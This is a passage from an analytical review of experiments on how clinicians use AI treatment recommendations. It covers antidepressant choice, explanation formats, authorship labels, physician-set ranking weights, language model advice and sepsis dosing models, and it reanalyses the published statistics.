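The evidence for such a clear division by experience is mixed. Among the dermatologists, those with more experience relied on the AI less, but the effect was tiny, and those with up to five years of experience gained about as much accuracy as the rest. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians. Of the 10 that examined whether experts follow AI recommendations less than non-experts,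 five found that they do and five found no clear relationship.

### Whether clinicians followed the model blindly

In the antidepressant experiment, the clinicians' mean score was 0.085 higher with correct recommendations than with incorrect ones. The difference would have been 1 if they had always prescribed the first drug recommended, and 0 if they had ignored the recommendations, so they were much closer to ignoring the model than to following it. The clinicians who knew least about machine learning agreed with the model most, but even they chose the recommended drug only about a third of the time.

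Changing one choice can alter the total score by at most 1 point, so replacing a good drug with a bad one at the top of the list must have changed at least eight or nine choices in every 100. The true number could be higher, since many changes would have lowered the score by only half a point. Across a large health system, even an error that changed one prescription in 12 could affect many patients.

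These numbers fit the risk of overreliance that Jacobs and colleagues describe. Jacobs went further on a slide in a later presentation, writing that years of clinical training "won't overcome an inaccurate recommendation". But the clinicians' average score with an incorrect recommendation was still 84% of their score without one, so their own judgment seems to have prevented most of the potential damage.

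The experiment also can't show automation bias, because it recorded which drug a clinician chose but not how they reached the decision. A clinician who prescribed venlafaxine to the patient with heart disease without reading the description would score 0, and so would one who read it carefully and decided that the blood pressure risk was manageable.

A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation might have chosen the same drug without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see its suggestions, and the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 57% of them. The AI also ran in other consultations with its suggestions hidden from the doctors. It was wrong in 47 of these, and the doctors made the same mistake in 40%. The difference was not statistically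 significant, and most of the agreement may have come from cases that were misleading for both the doctors and the AI. The antidepressant experiment compared clinicians with their own baseline, so it can measure the effect on the group, but it can't identify which individual choices the recommendation changed.

Clinicians in other settings have followed wrong recommendations much more often. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. Accepting or rejecting a single suggestion is a different task from choosing among two dozen antidepressants, and nurses may know less about the decision than psychiatrists do. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that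 separated correct from incorrect advice, and incorrect advice often made clinicians perform worse. The evidence that incorrect recommendations do some harm is therefore stronger than the evidence on how often clinicians follow them.

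## What explanations did, and what clinicians said about the advice

Developers often propose explanations as protection against a model's mistakes. If the screen shows why the software recommends venlafaxine, a doctor might notice that the reasons leave out the patient's heart disease. Jacobs and colleagues tested this by varying the text shown with each recommendation, and found no sign that any explanation protected clinicians from incorrect recommendations.

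### Four ways to present a recommendation

When there was no explanation, the clinician saw only the list of drugs and their scores. The placebo explanation added that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes". ICD-9 is a standard set of codes for recording diagnoses, so this sentence could describe almost any model built from health records and gives no information about the patient on the screen.

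The feature-based explanation highlighted four facts from the patient's medical history that contributed to the prediction. The heuristic-based explanation showed prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Two academic psychopharmacologists with an average of 12 years in practice put the rules together. Lage, Pradier and colleagues (2022) note in *Do clinicians follow heuristics in prescribing antidepressants?* that clinicians commonly learn such rules but that prescribing still varies widely.

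The recommendations were simulated, so the explanations did not show how any real model worked. A display of the features a real model used might sometimes expose an error, for example by showing that the model relied on an irrelevant fact, but this experiment could not test this.

The placebo was meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter at a university copying machine asked 120 people who were about to make copies to let someone else go first. When the favor was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. When the favor was large, 24% agreed with or without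 the empty reason, and 42% agreed if the experimenter claimed to be in a rush.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar experiment with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw an empty (placebo) explanation and four of the ten who saw a real one. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but Eiband and colleagues make a good case for including placebo explanations in such experiments. They also suggest testing whether the effect appears in high-risk decisions, such as medical ones.

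### Explanations did not prevent the harm

The table gives the mean accuracy score for each format, with 95% confidence intervals. The baseline score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355 to 0.433) | 0.298 (0.250 to 0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318 to 0.397) | 0.311 (0.262 to 0.359) |
| Feature-based | 0.397 (0.356 to 0.437) | 0.262 (0.214 to 0.310) |
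| Heuristic-based | 0.390 (0.352 to 0.428) | 0.327 (0.277 to 0.376) |

With correct recommendations, the explanation made no detectable difference (p = 0.239). The placebo explanation does not seem to have influenced prescribers as empty reasons influenced people at the copying machine. If an empty reason made clinicians more willing to accept the first drug, it should have raised scores when that drug was right and lowered them when it was wrong. Instead, scores were lower than with no explanation when the drug was right and higher when it was wrong, though the differences could easily be due to chance. This fits Langer and colleagues' view that people start to weigh the reason once a request burdens them.

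When the recommendations were incorrect, all four scores were below baseline, but only the feature-based one was significantly lower (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations did not solve the problem of incorrect recommendations and can make overreliance worse. Their data support the first claim much better than the claim about overreliance.

Testing whether feature-based explanations made bad advice more harmful requires comparing them with the same bad advice given without an explanation. The difference is 0.036, and the published confidence intervals imply a 95% range from about −0.03 to 0.10, so it could well be zero. The paper reports a significant effect of explanation type when recommendations were incorrect, but that test counted the baseline as an explanation type, so the result could be significant just because bad recommendations lower scores. The four formats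 did not differ significantly from one another.

The result also does not mean that the other three formats were safe. When incorrect recommendations came with no explanation, the score fell by 0.059, almost exactly the average fall for all incorrect recommendations. The average fall was statistically significant, but the fall for this format was not, because each format had only about 180 scored choices and the researchers rightly set a stricter threshold when making many comparisons.

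With incorrect recommendations, the score averaged 0.300 across the three formats that contained some text, compared with 0.298 for no explanation. The difference is close to zero, but the true average effect of adding text could be anywhere from a further loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06, and a gain of that size would cancel the harm.

Some later accounts overstate the finding. Jackson and colleagues, for example, list the experiment as one of three in which explanations led clinicians to accept incorrect recommendations more often. But in their overall count of 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm.

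*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports more favorable results, with diagnostic performance improving in 23 of 34 assessments. But many of these compared clinicians before and after they saw the AI's output, so some of the gain probably came from the prediction rather than the explanation. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations.

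Showing people an AI's answer before its explanation makes it possible to separate the effects of the two. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual logic puzzles, first alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the answer and was 49% after the explanation.

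Even when explanations improve accuracy, they may not help people catch more of the AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them.

### Whether brief reasons are more persuasive

Jacobs and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have accepted the feature-based explanations because they were brief and easy to read. They cite earlier research in which people judged explanations with fewer causes to be more probable. The feature-based explanations contained less information than the heuristic-based ones but, as Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge, did not have fewer causes.

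The gap between scores with correct and incorrect recommendations, which widens as clinicians follow the list more, fits this account. It was 0.135 with feature-based explanations, 0.096 with no explanations, 0.063 with heuristic-based explanations and 0.046 with the placebo. Each gap has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the order may be due to chance.

The placebo doesn't fit the theory, since it was also brief and easy to read but had the smallest gap. Perhaps a short reason persuades only if it is about the patient. Or length may not matter, and the effect may depend on whether the clinician can check the drug against the explanation. A clinician can use a rule that favors sedating drugs for insomnia to judge the recommended drug. Seeing "insomnia" in a list of contributing facts doesn't help with that, although it makes the recommendation look as if it were based partly on the insomnia.

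An experiment could test these ideas by changing one thing at a time. It could present the same four facts in a single line or in a paragraph, then add a prescribing rule while keeping the length the same, always with both correct and incorrect recommendations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.036 between two formats, it would need roughly 1,300 scored choices in each, about seven times as many as Jacobs and colleagues had with incorrect recommendations.

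Experiments with people who are not clinicians give little support to the idea that brief explanations are the dangerous ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied tutoring decisions, written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no significant effect. If highlighting is the closer match to a feature-based explanation, this result is the opposite of what we would expect if brevity were the danger.

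Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, came closer to the kind of test needed. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, and the average length was similar across styles. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change significantly. So an explanation can increase reliance without being unusually short.

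Explanations did help in at least one experiment. Cohen and colleagues also gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test, with an AI that was right on six of every ten. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw its written reasoning got 72.5% right. Those who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often when it was right, and when it was wrong they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other group. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference is large.

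A likely reason is that the question contains everything needed to check the argument, so a reader can go through the AI's reasoning line by line and find the step that fails. A psychiatrist given four facts about a patient has no such argument to follow, and no one can deduce from the vignette whether the drug will work. Of the formats in the antidepressant experiment, the prescribing rules came closest to a checkable argument. They also had the highest score when the recommendations were incorrect, though the difference from the other formats was not significant.

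### Confidence and helpfulness

Clinicians' confidence barely changed when incorrect recommendations lowered their accuracy by 16%. Mean confidence on the five-point scale was 3.67 at baseline, 3.65 with a correct recommendation and 3.62 with an incorrect one, and these differences could be due to chance. When an incorrect recommendation came with a feature-based explanation, accuracy was 27% below baseline, but mean confidence was the same as at baseline.

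Clinicians gave correct recommendations an average helpfulness rating of 3.52 and incorrect ones 3.40. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0012), so they did notice some difference in quality, but 0.12 points is very small given that the drugs were at opposite ends of the experts' ratings.

The overall level of these ratings is more striking than the difference. Clinicians rated the recommendations above the midpoint of the scale, even though their own accuracy was the same with and without them. The ratings may still be reasonable, because advice can feel helpful without improving the prescription. A list that agrees with what a doctor already planned to prescribe can reassure the doctor, and a list of five drugs may bring an overlooked option to mind.

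The type of explanation did not significantly affect confidence or helpfulness. In a later talk, Jacobs said on a slide that clinicians considered feature-based explanations more helpful. When recommendations were incorrect, feature-based explanations did have the highest mean helpfulness rating, at 3.48 compared with 3.36 to 3.38 for the other formats, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.573).

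### Familiarity with machine learning

The largest difference in the experiment was between clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with machine learning and those who said they were "extremely familiar" with it. The 40 in the first group chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for the 45 in the second.

Jacobs and colleagues infer that experience with machine learning may make clinicians less willing to use its recommendations, and that designers should take this into account. Greater familiarity also went with higher ratings of how helpful the recommendations were (r = 0.317), which is hard to explain if the familiar clinicians were skeptics who knew how often models fail. It also went with more confidence (r = 0.129) and lower accuracy (r = −0.188). The correlations are modest, with familiarity accounting for about 10% of the variation in helpfulness ratings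 and less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. Still, it is strange that clinicians who tended to find the advice more helpful hardly ever took it.

Careless answering could produce this whole pattern. Someone choosing at random among the 24 rated drugs would match the first recommendation about 4% of the time, which is very close to 5%. Random choices would also tend to be less accurate. Someone who clicked near the top of every scale would give high ratings for familiarity, confidence and the helpfulness of the recommendations, so the three ratings would correlate even if the things they measure were unrelated. Recruitment was open and paid, and the paper reports no attention check.

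Jacobs and colleagues do not report this; it is an inference from the published numbers. There are other possible explanations. For example, a clinician who ignored the list but prescribed carefully could also rarely match it, since several drugs were reasonable for each patient. The raw data could help decide between these explanations, because careless participants would probably have finished very quickly, scored badly even at baseline, and given similar ratings throughout.

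The 45 clinicians in the extremely familiar group were a fifth of the sample. If they all answered at random, the recommendations would have had no effect on them, and the effects on the other 175 clinicians would be about a quarter larger than the published averages, for both correct and incorrect recommendations. The experiment would then have underestimated how much clinicians respond to a model, including to its mistakes.

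*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found a much smaller effect of experience. People with prior AI experience switched to a wrong suggestion 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. The format most likely to mislead people was text for the inexperienced and bar charts for the experienced. Among inexperienced people who saw text, 73.3% switched when the AI was wrong and 76.7% when it was right, so they barely distinguished wrong suggestions from right ones.

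### Why good ratings do not show that a tool works

Companies and hospitals often evaluate software by asking users whether they trust it and find it helpful. The antidepressant experiment gives reason not to treat the answers as evidence of better decisions. A doctor persuaded by a bad recommendation will, almost by definition, think it was good. Clinicians can report how a recommendation felt, but they do not know what they would have prescribed without it, and in this experiment nobody told them whether they had chosen well.

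In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a certain percentage. A simulated AI gave an answer with one of two explanations, either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or four photographs of meals it classed as similar. The researchers excluded participants who failed common-sense questions such as "What color is the sky?"

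In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures*, the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients than when it showed similar meals, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either. When it was wrong, they got only 48% of the answers right with the ingredient lists, the version most of them preferred, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

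Preferences also changed with the task. When other participants predicted the AI's answers instead of judging the meals, 62% preferred the version with similar meals. A company could therefore get opposite results from two user surveys about the same explanations, depending on which task people did beforehand.

Examples are not always the safer format. In a stock-trading experiment described in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), examples led to more overreliance than features or rules when the AI was highly confident. A design that works for one kind of decision therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

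Clinicians can also accept a recommendation while rating it as less trustworthy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although they rated their trust in them about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale. They did so even though they lost points for it and saw the correct answer after every case. A hospital that looked only at the trust ratings would conclude that its staff could spot bad advice and would miss how often they followed it.

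People's ratings sometimes match how much an explanation helps them. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, people rated the AI's written reasoning highest for clarity and understanding, and it also helped them most. But in their visual puzzles, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. The researchers could distinguish the two cases only because they had also scored the answers. Ratings are more useful for predicting whether clinicians will use a tool. Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with negative attitudes toward AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations, so even an excellent tool may do little good if doctors dislike it.

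## Later vignette experiments on depression treatment

In the 220-clinician experiment, clinicians passed over most of the good recommendations, and the design could not show why. They might have distrusted software in general, or disliked a fixed list that took no account of what mattered to the patient. Two later experiments on depression treatment are relevant to these explanations. One changed only who had supposedly written the advice, and the other let physicians control how the software ranked the drugs. Both used invented patients, and neither scored the quality of the treatments clinicians chose.

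### The same advice under two labels

For *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues recruited 83 psychiatrists and psychiatry residents in Canada, 69 of them from one large hospital. Residents made up 58% of participants. Everyone read about four outpatient visits by Jane Smith, a fictional patient with moderate depression and social anxiety disorder. For each visit, they read the full clinical note and then a dashboard with charts of her symptoms and medication, a short summary of the note, and a treatment recommendation.

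The researchers randomly split the participants into two groups, which read the same summaries and recommendations. They told one group of 42 that AI had produced the text, and the other 41 participants that Jane's treating psychiatrist had written it.

At the first visit, Jane was improving on her medication, and the recommendation was to continue it. At the second visit, she was still improving, but the recommendation was to lower the dose, which goes against treatment guidelines. The third recommendation, a drug to treat her side effects, was correct, and the fourth again went against the guidelines. Participants rated how much they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were that it was right for Jane. The table gives the mean of the two ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

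| Recommendation | Labeled as a psychiatrist's | Labeled as AI | Difference | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.61 | 3.13 | −0.48 | 0.003 |
| Incorrect | 1.86 | 1.75 | −0.11 | 0.486 |

The AI label lowered ratings of good advice by about half a point and had no detectable effect on ratings of bad advice. Maslej and colleagues had expected the label to raise ratings because clinicians in earlier interviews had spoken well of such tools, but the interviewers had not asked them to compare the tools with a colleague.

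The claim that the label matters only when the advice is correct is weaker than the table suggests. It requires the label's effect to differ between correct and incorrect recommendations, and the test for that difference gave p = 0.079. The label could have lowered ratings of incorrect recommendations by as much as 0.43 points without the experiment detecting it. Those ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, so the label had little room to lower them. The experiment also used only two correct and two incorrect recommendations, which everyone saw in the same order.

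Preferring the psychiatrist's advice is also not necessarily a bias. The psychiatrist was Jane's own doctor, who had met her and might know things that were not in the notes, so it is reasonable to trust that advice a little more than a program's. A cleaner test would compare AI with a psychiatrist who had only read the file.

The AI label also lowered ratings of the note summaries, from 3.48 to 3.07 on average, whether the summary was good or bad. The drop was large for usefulness, smaller for accuracy, and not significant for whether the summary included the important information. To rate the last two, a participant has to compare the summary with the full note. Maslej and colleagues suggest that people use the label as a shortcut when they are not checking the content, and that it matters less once they check. They reached this explanation by exploring the data afterward, so it still needs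 a separate test. They also considered whether junior doctors were just reluctant to criticize a senior colleague, but residents reacted to the label no differently from the other participants.

Other experiments have found a similar penalty for advice labeled as coming from AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less reliable when the label named AI rather than a human as the author (*d* = 0.28). They rated it about as low when the label named a human and AI as joint authors (*d* = 0.29). If clinicians react the same way, telling them that a psychiatrist has reviewed a tool's output may not remove the penalty.

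Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists to rate answers to readers' letters in a newspaper advice column, without telling them whether the column's experts or GPT-4 had written each answer. The raters guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance. On average, they rated scientific quality at 3.75 out of 5 for answers they believed an expert had written and 2.93 for answers they attributed to AI. This difference is harder to interpret because they may have attributed an answer to AI when they thought it was poor. Maslej and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning authorship labels at random.

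### From ratings to prescriptions

The psychiatrists and residents read about Jane but did not treat her. A clinician who gives a correct recommendation a 3 instead of a 4 might still follow it, particularly when it is to continue a drug that is working. The half-point penalty therefore can't be converted into a number of rejected prescriptions.

Low ratings of bad advice don't guarantee safety either. Maslej and colleagues' participants rated correct recommendations 1.57 points higher than incorrect ones, while in the 220-clinician experiment the gap in helpfulness ratings was only 0.12 points. The two experiments used different errors and asked different questions, so these gaps don't show that the Canadian group was much better at catching errors. Lowering the dose of a drug that is working is a more obvious mistake than prescribing venlafaxine to someone with heart disease. A clinician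 can also find a list of five drugs helpful even if the first one is wrong, but can't reasonably agree with a single recommendation that is wrong. Asking clinicians whether they agree with a recommendation also prompts them to check it, and a busy clinic would not provide that prompt.

Clinicians may underrely on recommendations partly because they come from AI. The 220-clinician experiment could not test this because it attributed every recommendation to a model, but the label experiment suggests that clinicians might have accepted the same drug somewhat more often from a colleague. The label experiment also found no evidence that skepticism about AI protects patients. The gap between ratings of correct and incorrect recommendations was 1.75 points with the psychiatrist label and 1.38 with the AI label. Participants who thought they were judging a machine may therefore have distinguished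 good advice from bad slightly less well, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Physicians may be more wary of software when the decision is about a drug. For *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026), Kim, Ryan and colleagues surveyed 420 US family and internal medicine physicians between May 2023 and January 2024. Some considered whether to prescribe an SSRI to a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of depression, and others considered whether to refer a woman of the same age for an ADHD assessment. An invented tool called MedAssist gave advice in both cases. Physicians in the prescribing scenario trusted the tool's consistency 0.21 points less on a five-point scale and said they relied 0.15 points more on their own examination. These differences are small and come from exploratory analyses of many questions, and the scenarios differ in the illness as well as the decision. Every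 physician saw the tool, so the survey cannot show whether its advice changed anyone's prescription.

Kim and colleagues also gave some physicians a longer description of MedAssist that included where it was trained, the data used, and its AUC. The extra detail did not detectably change physicians' confidence or how effective they thought the tool was.

In the 220-clinician experiment, 20% of participants called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning. Only two of the 74 people (3%) who finished Maslej and colleagues' experiment and three of Kim and colleagues' 420 physicians (0.7%) gave the top rating for familiarity. Maslej and colleagues required an institutional email address, and Kim and colleagues drew their sample from the American Medical Association's physician file, whereas the 220-clinician experiment was open to anyone who saw the invitation. These differences strengthen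 the suspicion that some participants in the 220-clinician experiment answered carelessly, or at least suggest that the very familiar participants were unlike ordinary doctors.

### Letting the clinician set the weights

A model can estimate that one drug gives a patient a slightly better chance of remission and another a much lower risk of sexual side effects, but it can't determine how much the patient minds those side effects. Any program that ranks the drugs has to weigh remission against side effects, usually with a fixed rule that the user doesn't control.

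Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, tested what happens when physicians settle it themselves. They collected the data online between June and August 2022. Of 28 clinicians recruited, mainly through professional networks in Israel, Canada and the United States, 22 finished: 13 psychiatrists and nine primary care physicians. Each physician read about three patients and was supposed to record a choice of antidepressant for each before seeing any predictions. The software then showed simulated probabilities of remission, weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue for five drugs, and the physician chose again. Each patient came with a different one of three displays, paired at random:

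1. Charts and tables of the probabilities, with no overall score.
2. A ranked list, with weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on for that patient.
3. A ranked list, with weights that the physician set with sliders. The order changed as the sliders moved.

The two ranked lists used the same formula, a weighted average of the four outcomes:

*S* = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + *w*₄*v*₄) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄)

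Here *S* is a drug's score, each *v* is the predicted value of one outcome, converted to a common scale, and each *w* is the weight given to that outcome. Kleinerman and colleagues do not specify the conversion. A simple conversion uses the chance of remission and the chance of avoiding each side effect, so that a higher value is always better.

One of the patients, Emma, is a middle-aged professional with moderate to severe depression who worries a lot about weight gain and sexual dysfunction. For sertraline, the predicted chance of remission is 46%, and the risks are 5% for weight gain, 25% for sexual dysfunction and 11% for fatigue. Suppose her doctor cares mostly about remission and gives it a weight of 10 and each side effect a weight of 1. Sertraline's score is then

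(10 × 0.46 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.89) / 13 = 0.553.

If the doctor gives all four outcomes the same weight, the score is

(0.46 + 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.89) / 4 = 0.763.

The scores are meaningful only for ranking drugs under the same set of weights. Although sertraline's score rises from 0.553 to 0.763 when the weights change, it drops from first place to fourth. The table shows the predictions for Emma and the resulting scores.

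| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction | Fatigue | Score, remission weighted 10 | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% | 11% | 0.553 (1st) | 0.763 (4th) |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% | 8% | 0.550 (2nd) | 0.799 (2nd) |
| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 0.534 (3rd) | 0.790 (3rd) |
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% | 3% | 0.524 (4th) | 0.825 (1st) |
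| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% | 35% | 0.478 (5th) | 0.633 (5th) |

Bupropion and sertraline swap places in the ranking even though the predictions are unchanged. For a patient with Emma's worries, it could well be right to accept a chance of remission seven percentage points lower to cut the risk of sexual dysfunction from 25% to 5%, and that decision is for her and her doctor to make.

The ranking also depends on how the software converts the outcomes to a common scale, so the sliders do not give the doctor full control. Another common method rescales each outcome so that the best of the five drugs gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With equal weights, this puts venlafaxine first for Emma (0.783) and bupropion second (0.727). The five chances of remission span only seven points, but after rescaling, that range counts as much as the 49-point range for weight gain. A doctor who sets all the sliders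 to the same position probably does not realize that the software's designers chose the conversion method.

The sliders also can't account for risks the model leaves out. Jack, another of the three patients, has high blood pressure and diabetes. Because the display covers only remission and three side effects, venlafaxine ranks second for Jack under the remission-heavy weights used for Emma. His doctor has to remember the drug's effect on blood pressure without help from the display.

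### How to read the revision rates

Physicians changed their first choice most often when they set the weights themselves, and they rated that display the most useful. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Changed the first choice | Reported changing it | Mean usefulness, 1 to 5 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | 26.3% (5 of 19) | 54.5% | 3.27 | 405 seconds |
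| Expert-set weights | 15.8% (3 of 19) | 36.4% | 3.41 | 321 seconds |
| Physician-set weights | 33.3% (6 of 18) | 59.1% | 4.18 | 356 seconds |

The preference for physician-set weights is statistically significant against both of the other displays. The highest and lowest revision rates, 6 in 18 and 3 in 19, do not differ significantly in a simple comparison (p = 0.27). Ten of the 66 first choices are also missing.

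Kleinerman and colleagues suggest that experts dismiss a ranking based on someone else's rules but accept the model's predictions more readily when they set the rules themselves. One of the three physicians they interviewed afterward described weighing outcomes as "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing", but a primary care physician preferred the expert weights because "it felt like magic".

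The low revision rate with expert weights may simply reflect agreement. A physician whose first choice is already at the top of the list has no reason to change it, and experienced prescribers may often weigh remission and side effects much as the three senior psychiatrists did. Distinguishing agreement from dismissal requires knowing how often the physician's first choice differed from the top drug, and how often the physician switched in those cases. Küper and colleagues could calculate this for their dermatologists because they also knew which answers were correct. A revision rate alone does not measure overreliance or underreliance.

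The experiment by Kleinerman and colleagues also did not measure whether physicians' choices improved. No panel scored the drugs they chose before and after using the sliders, and none of the predictions was deliberately wrong, so the six physicians who changed their minds after using the sliders might have moved to better drugs or worse ones. Some might have changed their minds just because they were asked to choose again, and the experiment had no comparison group that reconsidered without the software.

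Clinicians can also use a slider to get the answer they already wanted. On the simple scale used above, each of Emma's five drugs ranks first under some combination of weights. Even mirtazapine does if only sexual dysfunction counts. One physician said the display "confirmed the decision I had in mind". The physician may have checked a sound decision, or may have adjusted the weights until that decision ranked first. Recording the weights before showing the ranking would help to distinguish these possibilities.

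The physicians' own reports are also unreliable. Across the three displays, they reported changing their initial choice 33 times out of 66, but the software recorded only 14 changes. Even if all ten trials with no recorded first choice had ended in a change, at least nine of those reports would not match what the physicians did. Some may have thought they were being asked whether the predictions had influenced their thinking.

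The researchers also had an interest in the result, since some of them are affiliated with Aifred Health, the company behind the ten-treatment model. They acknowledge the small sample and fairly call the work an exploratory pilot. It is most useful as a design for a larger experiment. This study recorded a first choice for each case, which the 220-clinician experiment did not, and a larger version could add expert scores like that experiment's. If some of the predictions were also deliberately wrong, it would show whether physicians who set the weights accept more good recommendations without also accepting more bad ones.

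The time the sliders take also needs to be tested in practice. Physicians spent about six minutes per patient with them, which would be nearly a third of a 20-minute primary care appointment.

### Language models

A prescriber in 2026 can also describe a patient to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what to prescribe. Most research on this has tested the chatbot's answers, not what clinicians do with them. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 14 studies of decision support, 13 of them based on vignettes. GPT-4 often chose appropriate antidepressants, but in many evaluations it also included poor or contraindicated ones. Such answers resemble the incorrect lists in the 220-clinician experiment.

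Newer models' answers also depend on who is asking and how. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) reports an audit of 41 models on 19 mental health vignettes, each presented as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models answered clinicians much as a colleague would and gave relatives and patients simpler, more hedged advice. When asked about one specific type of treatment, models more often suggested initial options that they had themselves rated below zero, usually with conditions attached. A doctor who asks which drug to prescribe may therefore get weaker suggestions than one who asks what would help the patient.

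The closest evidence on how physicians use such answers comes from a study that was not specifically about antidepressants. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases with 71% accuracy on their own and 83% with a language model's help. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 10% among Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they gave up the right answer 35% of the time, compared with 14% among the dermatologists.

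Physicians were much more likely to follow the model's advice when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. They adopted 77% of the correct answers they needed when the model gave a citation, and 34% when it did not. But they resisted only 35% of the incorrect answers that contradicted their own correct ones when there was a citation, compared with 92% without. This is a particular danger in prescribing, because a citation can be genuine and the drug still wrong for the patient. For example, a doctor who checks the reference may find a trial showing that venlafaxine works for depression in general, but the trial may have excluded people with heart disease.

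## Sepsis dosing experiments on screen and in simulated wards

Dosing experiments can measure smaller degrees of influence than experiments on drug choice. A doctor who sees a recommended dose can move part of the way toward it, while a psychiatrist who sees venlafaxine at the top of a list prescribes either that drug or a different one. Most dosing experiments concern sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Researchers have run them with vignettes on a computer screen and in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin as the patient.

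### The dosing decision and the AI Clinician

Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors raise it with fluids through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that too much fluid can collect in the lungs, that vasopressors can disturb the heart rhythm, and that it is unclear which to favor early on. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. The guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the order of treatment.

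Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn these doses from hospital records, in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that lead to the best long-term result. The training data came from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), who rebuilt the system for *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, describe how it works:

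1. It splits each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigns each block to one of 750 states, which are groups of similar patients.
2. It sorts treatments into 25 combinations, from five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.
3. For each state *s* and treatment *a*, it estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) from what happened to earlier patients, with survival as a reward and death as a penalty.
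4. It recommends the treatment with the highest *Q* for the patient's current state.

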